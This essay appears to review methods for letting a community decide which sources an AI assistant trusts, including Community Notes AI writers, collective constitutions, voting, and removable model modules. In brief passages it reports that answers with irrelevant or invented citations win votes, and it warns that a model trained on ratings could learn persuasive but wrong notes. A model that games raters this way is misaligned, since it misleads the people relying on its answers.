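X began admitting AI note writers to Community Notes in September 2025, but human raters still decide which notes appear. By mid-November a bot had written the most notes, 1,143, according to *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025). The Community Writer, which the Community Notes team runs, now writes the most notes. In June 2026 it produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that raters accepted as helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

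Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, give the most detailed account of how raters respond to AI-written notes. Both had worked on the RLCF proposal, but here they tested their own AI writer, which had not been trained on ratings. It published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters accepted 13.07 percent of the AI notes and 18.02 percent of the human ones.

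Timing probably explains much of that gap. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. The median AI note therefore collected 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the bridging formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, but the difference in acceptance rates was no longer statistically significant.

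The AI and the human writers used different sources. Reuters appeared in 7.7 percent of the AI notes and 1.6 percent of the human notes, while links to posts on X appeared in 4.2 percent of the AI notes and 18.7 percent of the human notes. Li and Bakker converted Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting to a scale from 0 to 5, on which the AI's sources averaged 3.48 and the human writers' sources 3.21. But the site had rated only 38.4 percent of the links in the human notes, and many of the unrated links led to social media. A post on X can be the best available evidence when the dispute is about where a video came from.

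Raters can attach tags to explain a rating. Those who found a note at least somewhat helpful tagged it as citing good sources 58.2 percent of the time for AI notes and 51.2 percent for human ones. Training on ratings can't explain this difference. GPT-5 mini wrote the notes from research by Grok 4 Fast, with a prompt that asked for sources from across the political spectrum, so the choice of sources reflects that prompt and whatever preferences the two models already had. The AI notes did especially well on health and medicine, which Li and Bakker attribute to the abundance of authoritative sources in those fields. That's reassuring for the association's questions about dosage, but it's little evidence of how well a model would choose sources on how exhaustion affects a working week.

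The Community Writer comes closer to RLCF. One of its two writing models, CN Grok, had extra training that Miller and colleagues describe as using "inputs about what people previously found helpful". They don't describe the reward or the training method, so we can't tell whether it followed the 2025 proposal. Ratings also help select notes. Each writing model drafts up to three notes, and a small model trained on past ratings picks the best. Another model, trained to predict whether raters will accept a note, rejects weak candidates. After publication, the system deletes notes with poor early ratings, sometimes after only three ratings.

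Together these steps let the Community Writer produce its 52 percent of accepted notes with 22 percent of all ratings, which is impressive. But choosing the right posts and withdrawing failures quickly could explain much of this result, and Miller and colleagues don't separate those effects from the effect of training. They also don't report whether the training changed which sources the model cites.

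They could start on that with little extra work by comparing the sites that CN Grok and the ordinary Grok 4.20 cite, since both draft notes on the same posts. But the models get different prompts, so this comparison wouldn't separate the effects of training from those of instructions. CN Grok's prompt includes a list of the sources that users most often suggested when they asked for a note, in the form of links to posts on X. A fair test would give both models the same prompt, including the same list. Outsiders may struggle to repeat the training, because X forbids developers from using its API or content to train foundation or frontier models.

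The list of suggested sources deserves more attention because it lets users tell the model directly what to read, without having to infer their preferences through training. The association could copy this by letting members attach a forum thread to a question. It could also copy the selection step without retraining its rented model, by having the assistant draft several answers and using a small model trained on members' ratings to pick one.

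Human raters still have the final say over notes on X, but a few bot operators now decide what most of them get to rate. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* complained in May 2026 that power had moved to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", whose bots favour certain languages and topics because of how their operators built them. The bots probably favour certain sources for the same reason. Although raters can reject a note that cites a poor website, they can't reward a good source that no bot looks up.

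### Which source earned the rating?

Suppose members give an average rating of 0.8 to an answer that cites both the leaflet and the forum. The rating may be due mostly to the leaflet, the forum, or the answer's tone. Another thousand ratings of the same answer would make the average more precise but wouldn't show which of these mattered most. That requires ratings of a second answer that differs in one source.

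Imagine that the association writes every version and gets these ratings:

| Sources in the answer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 |
| Leaflet only | 0.5 |
| Forum only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The forum's value depends on what else is in the answer. Adding the forum to an answer based on the leaflet raises the rating by 0.3, but adding it to an answer with no sources raises it by only 0.1. Members might like reading about other patients' exhaustion once an official source has told them the dose, but distrust the same stories on their own. Measuring five sources would take six versions of an answer if their contributions added up, but it takes 32 if every combination can matter.

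The number of ratings needed also grows quickly as the difference between two versions shrinks. Suppose members rate each version "helpful" or "not helpful", and 80 percent like one version while 50 percent like the other. By a standard statistical calculation, about 36 independent ratings of each version give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the figures are 55 and 50 percent, each version needs about 1,560 ratings, more than a small association could collect if it wants to test many sources on several topics.

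The versions also have to match in every other respect. Removing the forum usually removes the descriptions of exhaustion too, so a lower rating could mean that members wanted those descriptions and didn't care where they came from. To test the source alone, the association would have to attribute the same description to the forum in one version and the regulator in another. With a real medicine that would be a lie, and somebody might act on it. Using an invented tablet avoids the problem, provided that members know it's invented.

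Community Notes has an easier version of this problem because its notes are short and cite few sources. In Li and Bakker's data, human notes cited 1.23 links on average and AI notes 1.51. When a note has a single link, a tag for "missing or unreliable sources" almost certainly refers to that link. An assistant's answer about a medicine could cite five or six pages, and a tag on the whole answer would leave it mostly unclear which page the rater meant. The association would do better to let members tap a citation and mark that source as useful or not.

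### More citations win, relevant or not

People may also reward an answer for citing sources they haven't opened. *Search Arena* was a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes there in seven weeks. To find out which features of an answer went with winning, they fitted a model of this form:

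$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_k \beta_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the general strengths of the two AI systems, $d_k$ is the difference between the answers on feature *k*, on a common scale, and $\beta_k$ is how much that feature counts. The last column below converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer one unit higher on the feature would win an otherwise even contest.

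| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims for which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.273 | 57% |
| Cites technical sites such as Stack Overflow | 0.073 | 52% |
| Cites community platforms such as Substack | 0.061 | 52% |
| Cites social media | 0.057 | 51% |
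| Cites Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as genuine ones. Among the irrelevant cases, Miroyan and colleagues found answers that invented a connection to the page, cited something only loosely related, or drifted from what the page said. Claims that the cited page contradicted had no significant effect on winning, so voters didn't noticeably punish them.

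A reward model trained on these votes would learn to favour long answers with many links well before it learned which links to prefer. The effects of source type are real but tiny, and some of them may have little to do with trust. In rejected answers that cited Wikipedia, Miroyan and colleagues found broad articles that didn't address the question and pages too old for a question about current events. Yang had earlier found no clear link between the quality of news outlets and votes, which also suggests that votes may not reflect trust in sources.

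This evidence is correlational, so something else about the answers could explain the pattern. Miroyan and colleagues checked whether pages supported claims in only about 800 conversations, and they relied on a language model for those checks.

The association could check that an answer's links support its claims before asking members to rate it. If it dropped every answer that failed, the model could no longer learn from members' votes to pad its answers with irrelevant links. The Community Writer already does something similar for posts with pictures or video. One of its filters compares a screenshot of the post with full-page screenshots of the cited sources, and if a note claims that a picture comes from somewhere else, the cited page has to contain exactly that picture.

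### Upvotes, citations and campaigns

Reddit users already rate comments by voting them up or down in thousands of forums called subreddits. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) turned these votes into about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits. They counted one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still received at least twice as many upvotes, because early comments have more time to collect votes. They put the subreddit's name in front of each question and trained Llama 2 7B on the pairs with DPO.

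Human judges guessed which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. They picked answers from the model trained with subreddit names 46.5 percent of the time and answers from a model trained without them 37.1 percent of the time, and called the rest ties. When the researchers gave the first model the name of a random subreddit instead of the correct one, GPT-4 judged its answers worse in all five subject areas. So one model can learn different preferences for different communities and switch between them when given a community's name. The association might use the same method to mark questions from members with severe side effects.

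Kumar and colleagues didn't measure source use, and a model could hardly have learned it from their data, because they removed every post and comment that contained a web address. Their history subreddits would have made a good test, since r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with cited sources and r/History has no such rule. Upvote totals also don't show who voted for what, so in a divided community nobody can use them to calculate a bridging score or separate a minority's preferences from the majority's.

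Academic citations are closer to a judgment about sources, because a researcher who cites a paper has chosen it over others. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use the same name as the Community Notes proposal, reinforcement learning from community feedback, for a different method. They built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained a model called Scientific Judge to tell from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. The largest version trained from Alibaba's Qwen3 models got 82.7 percent right, up from 69.7 percent before training. On papers from 2025, published after its training data ended, it got 83.1 percent right.

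Scientific Judge then provided the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research ideas. Scientific Thinker wrote several ideas for each starting paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. Citation counts measure popularity, and this method does not require agreement between people who usually disagree.

The tests cover predicted citations and the quality of ideas, but don't show which sources either model would rely on to answer a question. A community could adapt the first half of the method to judge sources. If members often link to certain forum threads when they answer each other, a judge trained on those links could learn to recognise threads that other patients find useful. Matching threads by topic and date would matter as much as it does for papers, because older threads have had more time to gather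 links. Links would still be an imperfect sign of trust, since people also link to posts to argue with them.

Dobby, a model from the blockchain project Sentient, has the boldest claim to belong to a community. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) defines loyalty as community ownership, alignment and control. Dobby's developers fine-tuned two Llama models on material about cryptocurrency and libertarian thought, synthetic examples, general instructions and safety data. They collected some of the data from the community in a small campaign, but did not use ratings of answers. In future, Sentient wants to gather opinions automatically and weight them by each owner's financial stake, which is nearly the opposite of bridging. In a patients' association, that weighting would let a wealthy donor outvote the people who take the tablet.

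Oh and colleagues say that Dobby stays "steadfast" even when users try to argue it out of its values, but their white paper gives no measurements of this or of the sources Dobby uses. Steadfastness would also be the wrong aim for source weighting. If the regulator found a serious error in its leaflet, or the forum turned out to be full of paid posts, members would want their assistant to change how it weights that source.

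### Keeping the answers from converging

Even a well-designed reward can make every answer alike. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximise the predicted bridging score would soon settle on a "safe, bland optimum", because the surest way to please people who disagree is to avoid anything that any of them dislikes. In the association's case, the model might quote the leaflet on everything and leave out the forum, whose stories some members find alarming. They also worry that an AI system could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, which is a worse danger.

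To counter blandness, they propose rewarding exploration as well. A note would get a bonus for an unusual style, a different angle on the question, or different research, and the model would learn from the variety in human-written notes. How large the bonus should be is an open question. Novelty has no value in itself when somebody asks about a dose, and the bonus could reward a note for citing a supplement seller's website just because the source is new. The association could avoid this by rewarding variety only among sources that members have already approved for the topic.

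Exploration would also help to show which source earned a rating. Tong and colleagues trained their models with *group relative policy optimisation*, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training compares them. If answer *i* has reward $r_i$, the training signal is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

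where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose the assistant writes four answers about side effects. Two use the forum and have a reward of 0.8, and two don't and have a reward of 0.5. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation 0.15, so the signals are +1 and −1, and training moves the model towards the forum. If all four answers had relied on the leaflet, any differences in reward would have come from something else, such as length or tone, and the members' opinion of the forum could not have affected the model at all.

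A model that already prefers official sources will often produce such a group. The association could prevent this by giving the model both the leaflet and the forum for half of the answers to each question and only the leaflet for the rest, with the same target length throughout. Members' ratings for each question would then contain some information about the forum, though the association would still need a great many ratings.

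## Can a community set source priorities by writing principles?

The association could ask members to write down what they want, in sentences such as "Give weight to patients' experience", instead of inferring it from ratings. A *constitution* is a written list of principles that developers use to train or guide a model. It is easier to debate than paid raters' choices, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues. But even a sentence that everyone understands can leave a model a lot of room to choose between the leaflet and the forum.

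### From public statements to a trained model

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, has two stages. First, the model revises its own answers to fit a set of written principles and learns from the revisions. Then a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices replace human ratings in reinforcement learning.

Anthropic wrote the original principles itself. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected principles from the public instead, and trained what they believe was the first language model based on principles collected this way. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the population by age, gender, income and geography, but admitted only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it. Participants used a modified version of Polis to vote on short statements, 21 of them supplied by the researchers,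 and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

They ranked these by group-aware consensus, a Polis score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took statements from the top until they also had 95, which put the threshold at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced a public constitution of 75 principles.

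The researchers then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 | 22 |

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply. The 22-point lead, which means winning about 53 percent of the time, was barely statistically significant. The difference in helpfulness wasn't significant.

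The public model showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, which only the public constitution mentions. On political opinion surveys, neither model leaned noticeably more conservative or liberal than the other. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

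So the public's principles changed some of the model's behaviour with little loss of ability. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that constitutions can change a model. It describes Snowdon, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 that a lab run by Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London realigned to chosen values using custom constitutions. Snowdon's score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3 percent, but its score in adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9 to 78.8. An association that retrained a model on its own principles would need to check for similar damage.

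### What the public constitution said about sources

None of the 75 principles ranks sources or mentions regulators, newspapers or personal testimony. Several concern evidence and balance. Under these, the model should prefer answers that stick to facts rather than opinion, present all sides of a situation, acknowledge more than one correct answer, avoid claims made without high confidence, and encourage the user to look at other sources.

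One participant's statement came closer to a rule about evidence: "The AI should only use factual, verifiable information." The researchers merged it with two similar statements and dropped the word "verifiable". The final principle favours the answer that is "most grounded in facts" and most accurate. That edit was reasonable for a general chatbot, but it removed the word that would have been useful to a community that cares about sources.

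The principles can also conflict in the tablet case. If the model presents all sides, it might offer the forum's half dose as a legitimate alternative. If it favors facts over opinion, it might leave out how exhaustion affects people's work. Huang and colleagues didn't set priorities between principles and left the model to make the trade-offs. Anthropic's constitution had a principle against giving medical advice or an impression of medical authority. The public constitution had no close equivalent, although a similar statement was among the 21 that participants started with.

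The principles may have changed what the model treated as authoritative. When asked whether the moon landings were faked, the public model explained the evidence that they happened, while the other model replied that it had no view. But two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the example doesn't show how often the models differ in this way. None of the main evaluations gave a model conflicting documents and measured which it followed, so the effect on source weighting is unknown. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution in general.

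The selection rule probably favours vague principles. Members who disagree about the forum can all vote for "be reliable", so that statement scores well, while "trust the forum on side effects" divides them and is rejected. In the experiment, a statement putting the common good above individual rights and another putting individual liberty above collective welfare both failed because the groups didn't agree on them.

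### Principles applied at the time of the answer

CIP, which took part in that experiment, later built Community Models to let any group write a constitution and use it without training a model. Members propose and vote on principles in Polis. When someone asks a question, the model analyses it against the constitution, drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the principles and revises it before showing it to the user.

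For the association, the criticism step might flag that a draft about side effects leaves out patients' experience, and the revision could add it. But if the search component fetched no forum posts, the model could add only what it had learned in training or made up. The principles would therefore need to guide the search as well as the writing.

The three groups that CIP describes wanted different things. Sri Lankan journalists who covered technology policy wanted a model that worked in Sinhala, Tamil and English, understood local government, and explained technical ideas with local examples. Their principles on data protection followed Sri Lankan law. Nigerian digital influencers wanted the model to warn about privacy, misinformation and cultural offence, and to suggest solutions from local communities before outside interventions. People returning from long imprisonment wanted answers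 that took account of trauma and the power parole officers had over them.

Two of these constitutions contain something close to a source priority. "A lawyer before a parole officer" and "local solutions before outside ones" each rank two alternatives, which is much more useful to a model than "be fair". But these principles are about whom to consult or what to recommend, and CIP reports no measurements of how the principles changed the answers.

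All three groups finished a constitution, but their chatbots got little use, so CIP turned to collective rules for institutions. CIP also noticed that people tend to propose abstract values before they identify concrete needs, and it suggests starting from questions that existing models get wrong. A patients' association could easily do this by collecting answers that misled its members and asking which source the model should have used.

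### Voting on how a model should change

Another way to make the decision more concrete is to offer a short list of changes. Sharma, Potter and colleagues tried this in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, with 114 Americans on a platform called Inclusive.AI. Participants considered an AI model's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, first with a chatbot and then in a group. They then divided tokens among four options: keep the model as it was, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions.

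The researchers assigned participants to one of four voting systems. Votes were proportional to tokens in weighted voting and to the square root of tokens in quadratic voting, where four tokens gave two votes. Under each rule, members of one group had equal numbers of tokens, while in the other group a fifth of the members held 80 percent of the tokens.

In all four groups, participants gave the largest average share of their tokens, between 33 and 43 percent, to more specific facts. The other options also came in the same order in every group. The voting system had a clearer effect on how participants felt about the process. Those with quadratic voting or equal tokens worried less about unexpected outcomes. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the result.

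Sharma and colleagues chose quadratic voting partly to help minorities, but it sometimes helps them less than weighted voting does. Suppose each of the association's hundred members has 100 tokens. The twenty with severe exhaustion put all of theirs on "use the forum more", and the eighty who feel fine spread theirs evenly over four other changes. With weighted voting, the forum and the four other changes each get 2,000 votes. With quadratic voting, the forum gets 200 votes and the others get 400 each. Quadratic voting limits the power of people who hold many tokens, but also of people who have no more tokens than anyone else and put them all on one thing they care about.

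The winning option has the same weakness as the public constitution, since "more specific facts" leaves open whose facts the model should use. One participant had gone further in the discussion, suggesting that the model check the debaters' claims and cite a source.

### From examples back to principles

OpenAI has asked people to judge particular answers, rather than write principles, and used their reactions to revise the Model Spec, its published rules for its models. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each one, and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time.

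Where they disagreed, a reasoning model or a researcher proposed changes to the rules. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants, so it can't be sure the new rules express what they meant. The company also calls the Model Spec "inherently underspecified" and acknowledges that a different model might rank the answers differently under the same rules. The 80 percent therefore measures agreement with GPT-5's interpretation of the text.

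A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the criteria that people in that study rated or wrote for individual prompts. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, some of which concern sources. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion calls for references to real trials of the policy and to academic studies. This source priority applies to a single topic, so it is much closer to the weight *w*(*s*, *t*) than anything in the public constitution.

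Participants rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). An answer's score adds up the criteria it meets:

$$S(a)=\frac{1}{S_{\max}}\sum_k x_k(a)\,\bar r_k\,n_k^{1/4}$$

Here $x_k(a)$ is 1 if answer *a* meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't, $\bar r_k$ is the average rating, $n_k$ is the number of people who rated the criterion, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest sum any answer could reach. In a second study with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 percent of the time. When Hitzig and colleagues combined the participants' rankings into one, the scores matched that ranking's order for about 75 percent of pairs.

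Averaging the ratings can nearly cancel a strong preference held by a minority of the association. If the twenty members with severe exhaustion rate "describe what forum members report" at +9 and the other eighty rate it at −2, the average is 0.2. Meeting that criterion would add 0.63 to an answer's sum, while meeting one that everyone rated at +5 would add 15.8. The dataset also has a shorter version, with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, which would probably drop the forum criterion. The full version keeps the disagreement, so it is the better starting point for a divided community. But only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so we can't tell from the ratings whether an unusual idea about sources has one supporter or hundreds.

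### How much one principle leaves open

Suppose the association's members agree on "The AI should give weight to patients' experience". Reworded like the principles in the American experiment, it becomes "Choose the response that gives the *most* weight to patients' experience". Members may have wanted the model only to consider the forum, but the new wording tells it to favor the forum in every comparison. If one answer recommends the leaflet's dose and another recommends the forum's half dose, the model could reasonably pick the half dose. With the original wording, however, the model can't use the principle to choose between two answers that both give some weight to patients' experience.

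The phrase could apply to the newspaper and the leaflet as well as the forum. The newspaper also describes what patients go through, and the leaflet's list of side effects may well be based on reports from patients in clinical trials. A model that quoted only the leaflet could therefore be said to comply.

Even if everyone agrees that "patients' experience" means the forum, the principle permits almost any weighting. Suppose the weight on side effects is divided among the three sources, with every possible division equally likely. The table shows the share of divisions that still qualify as requirements are added one at a time.

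| Requirements so far | Divisions that qualify |
|---|---|
| The forum gets some weight | nearly all |
| It gets more than the newspaper | 1 in 2 |
| It also gets more than the leaflet, and the leaflet gets more than the newspaper | 1 in 6 |
| The forum gets no more than half | 1 in 24 |

A forum share of 1 percent and one of 99 percent both satisfy the original principle. The last row is fairly precise, but it requires members to set numerical weights, which they could do faster with a form. None of these requirements covers dosage, so a model could trust the forum on dosage questions even though members don't want it to.

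### Narrowing a principle with cases

Members may find it easier to judge an answer than to choose a number. Huang and colleagues suggest supplementing broad principles with people's judgments of particular cases, and *OpenAI x DFT*, which describes an OpenAI-funded trial with 500 Americans, used divisive situations such as a request for advice about abortion. The association could attach three rulings to its principle:

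| Question | Members' ruling |
|---|---|
| Can I halve my dose? | Follow the leaflet. Mention the forum only to warn against copying it. |
| Will I be able to work? | Start with the forum's accounts and say where they come from. |
| How common is the exhaustion? | Give the leaflet's figure and explain that people who feel fine rarely post. |

These cases separate questions that the principle combines. They rule out both a model that ignores the forum and one that follows it everywhere, without requiring anyone to choose between 40 and 50 percent.

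A new question may still not clearly match any one case. If a member asks whether she can drink alcohol while taking the tablet, and forum users have described doing so without trouble, the model could treat this as a question about daily life or about safety. The rulings are more useful if members record their reasons. If they ruled that the model should follow the leaflet on doses because a mistake could injure someone, the model should follow it on alcohol too. Courts have long dealt with the same difficulty, and *Statutory AI* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues that uses theories of how judges read statutes to make models apply written principles more consistently.

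Cases won't help when members understand each other and still disagree. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version with equal standing, and the same body drafts them all so that the minority's text is written just as well. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, is shared by a group, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle.

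The association's dispute over how much of an answer to devote to exhaustion would qualify, so the twenty members could have their own version of the principle. A dispute over the correct dose wouldn't qualify, however many members preferred the forum's figure. Beltoft and colleagues tested their procedure with simulated citizens and a simulated committee, so it isn't yet known how a language model would handle two versions of the same principle.

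## Should source weights be trained in, or chosen when a question is asked?

Members may change their minds about the source weights they agreed on. Suppose they learn that the tablet's manufacturer paid for articles on the newspaper's health pages, including the one that called the side effects mild. They vote to stop using the newspaper for anything medical. If the association has fine-tuned its assistant to rely on the newspaper, that reliance is encoded somewhere in billions of parameters, and nobody can look up the newspaper's weight and set it to zero. The main alternative is to keep the weights outside the model and apply them each time somebody asks a question.

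### Control for users and for owners

The most ambitious version of this idea is *attribution-based control* (ABC), which comes from Andrew Trask and OpenMined, the non-profit he directs. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, Trask and Strahm (2025) say that an AI system has ABC if users can control which sources contribute to the answers they get, and data owners can control which answers their data supports. The system can use any technology to do this. In OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)*, data owners also decide how much to contribute to each answer.

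A member could then switch the newspaper off for her own questions without waiting for a vote. The forum's users could let the assistant use their posts to answer questions about living with exhaustion but not about dosage, which would keep the half dose out of its advice. But owners can also use this right against patients. For example, the manufacturer could offer its trial data for every question except ones about side effects.

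### Why one set of trained weights blocks both choices

OpenMined's position paper *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025) attributes the problem to two operations, addition and copying. Training adjusts the same parameters in response to every document, and a sum doesn't show what was added, just as a total of 7 could come from 1 and 6 or from 2 and 5. A developer can't subtract the newspaper's contribution without knowing what it was. The developer could retrain the model without the newspaper, but doing so after every vote would be impractical.

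Once a developer has a copy of the forum's posts, the forum's users can't decide which answers the posts support. That decision belongs to the developer if the resulting model stays private, or to everyone who downloads the model if the developer publishes it.

OpenMined wants to divide a model into a shared part and a separate section for each source. The shared part would hold what nearly all sources have in common, such as grammar, logic and arithmetic, and each section would hold the particular facts from its source. An answer would draw only on the sections that both the user and the owner allowed. Owners would keep their sections on their own computers and contribute over an encrypted network, so they wouldn't have to give anyone a copy.

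The position paper suggests sorting information into the two parts with *differential privacy*, a set of methods that limit how much any one source can affect a result and add random noise to hide whatever effect remains. Information that survives must be common to many sources. But in the tablet case, if a hundred websites repeat the newspaper's claim that the side effects are mild, the filter could treat the claim as common knowledge and put it in the shared part, where no user or owner could switch it off.

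The position paper lists three assumptions that still need testing: that privacy filters can separate common from source-specific information, that developers can divide the source-specific part by source, and that they can combine the parts efficiently. Its best evidence is RETRO, a 2022 model that looked up passages in a database while generating text. According to the paper, RETRO matched GPT-3 with about 25 times fewer parameters. That suggests a database can replace many of a model's parameters, but it doesn't show that the remaining parameters are free of any one source's influence.

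Trask and Strahm are much more confident, and call ABC "an achievable present reality", though they also say that nobody has yet assembled the components. In their essay, they ask the American government to fund that work, so the position paper's list of assumptions is the better guide to how much is known.

### FlexOlmo's removable modules

One working model already has some of these properties. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a *mixture of experts*, a common design in which each layer of a transformer has several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Developers normally train all the experts together. Shi and colleagues designed theirs so that each data owner can train one privately:

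1. The developers train a public model on web text that anyone may use.
2. Each owner takes a copy and adds a second module to every layer, which starts as a duplicate of the public one.
3. The owner trains only the new module and its entry in the router. Everything else stays fixed, which keeps modules from different owners compatible.
4. The owners hand over their modules but not their data, and the developers put the modules side by side in one model.

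For a token represented by the numbers *x*, the layer's output is

$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}p_i\,M_i(x),\qquad p=\operatorname{softmax}(W_r x)$$

where $M_i$ is a module, $p_i$ is its share, and each row of $W_r$ is one owner's entry in the router. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and only the *k* modules with the highest scores take part. To exclude an owner's data, the developers delete the module and its row, with no further training.

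Suppose three modules process a token, with shares of 0.5 for the public module, 0.3 for the newspaper and 0.2 for the forum. If the members vote against the newspaper and it is removed, the formula rescales the public module's share to 0.71 and the forum's to 0.29. The forum's share rises by almost half, although the members voted only on the newspaper. This could happen in an answer about dosage.

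Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven datasets, including news, academic papers and Reddit posts. Most were stand-ins for text that its owners might not share. Across 31 tasks, the public model averaged 42.4 and the combined model averaged 52.4. In the abstract, they report an average relative improvement of 41 percent, but the increase from 42.4 to 52.4 is about 24 percent.

In a smaller test with three private modules, FlexOlmo kept the data separate and averaged 47.8. A mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. To produce answers, a later version with three active modules used 2.5 times as much computation as a conventional model the size of one module.

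When the researchers removed FlexOlmo's news module, the model got worse at writing news articles and changed little on unrelated tasks. This is the experiment closest to the association's case, and it shows that removal works without retraining. But the news test had a language model judge how well FlexOlmo wrote news, which doesn't show whether FlexOlmo stopped repeating claims it had learned from the news.

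Removing a module removes everything the model learned from its owner's copy of the data, because no other parameters trained on that copy. But the model keeps what it learned from a copy of the newspaper's article on a website in the public data, or from a Reddit thread that quoted it. The module also covered news in general, so the association would have lost every newspaper at once by removing it. Shi and colleagues trained each module on 50 billion tokens, equivalent to 50 million articles of 1,000 tokens each, far more than most newspapers have published. *FlexMoRE* (2026) proposes much smaller modules that attach to the public one, which might make a module per newspaper practical.

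FlexOlmo gives data owners less control than it gives users. In the model card *Flex-public-7B-1T*, Ai2, the institute that led the project, promises that contributors can deactivate their data at any time. Whoever runs the model can do that, but Ai2 publishes its models for download, so an owner who withdraws can't stop people who already have a copy from using the data.

Owners also have to accept a small privacy risk. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from its mathematics training data, and it reproduced 0.7 percent of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1 percent for a model not trained on that data. They recommend differential privacy for sensitive text, which surely includes posts on a forum where patients describe their illnesses.

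An association can't get the same control by deleting experts from an ordinary model. *EMO* (2026) found that standard mixture-of-experts models break down when only some of their experts are kept, so it trained a new model to make such subsets usable. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed one expert to which a model routed a concept such as religion, and found no reliable loss specific to that concept, possibly because other experts compensated.

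Developers can try to move knowledge into removable experts afterwards, but the removal is incomplete. In one result from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), deleting those experts cut a model's hazardous-knowledge test score from 81.8 to 62.9 percent and its general-knowledge score from 80.4 to 78.6 percent. A newspaper's claims about one tablet would probably be harder to isolate than a whole field of knowledge.

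### Lists and prompts

The association could also keep its weights in a file that members can read and edit. Before the assistant's search component passes documents to the model, it would use this file to drop or demote sources that members don't trust on the topic.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* applies source weights when a question is asked, multiplying each document's similarity to the question by the weight of its source. The weights include 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news and 0.40 for user-generated content. If the newspaper's article has a similarity of 0.8 and the government leaflet 0.6, the article ranks first, by 0.60 to 0.54. After the vote, the members could cut the newspaper's weight to 0.1, which would lower the article's score to 0.08 starting with the next question.

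The association would need to change two things about those weights. They are set by type of source, so lowering the weight for established news would lower it for every newspaper. They also don't vary by topic, so the forum's weight would stay at 0.40 even for questions about side effects.

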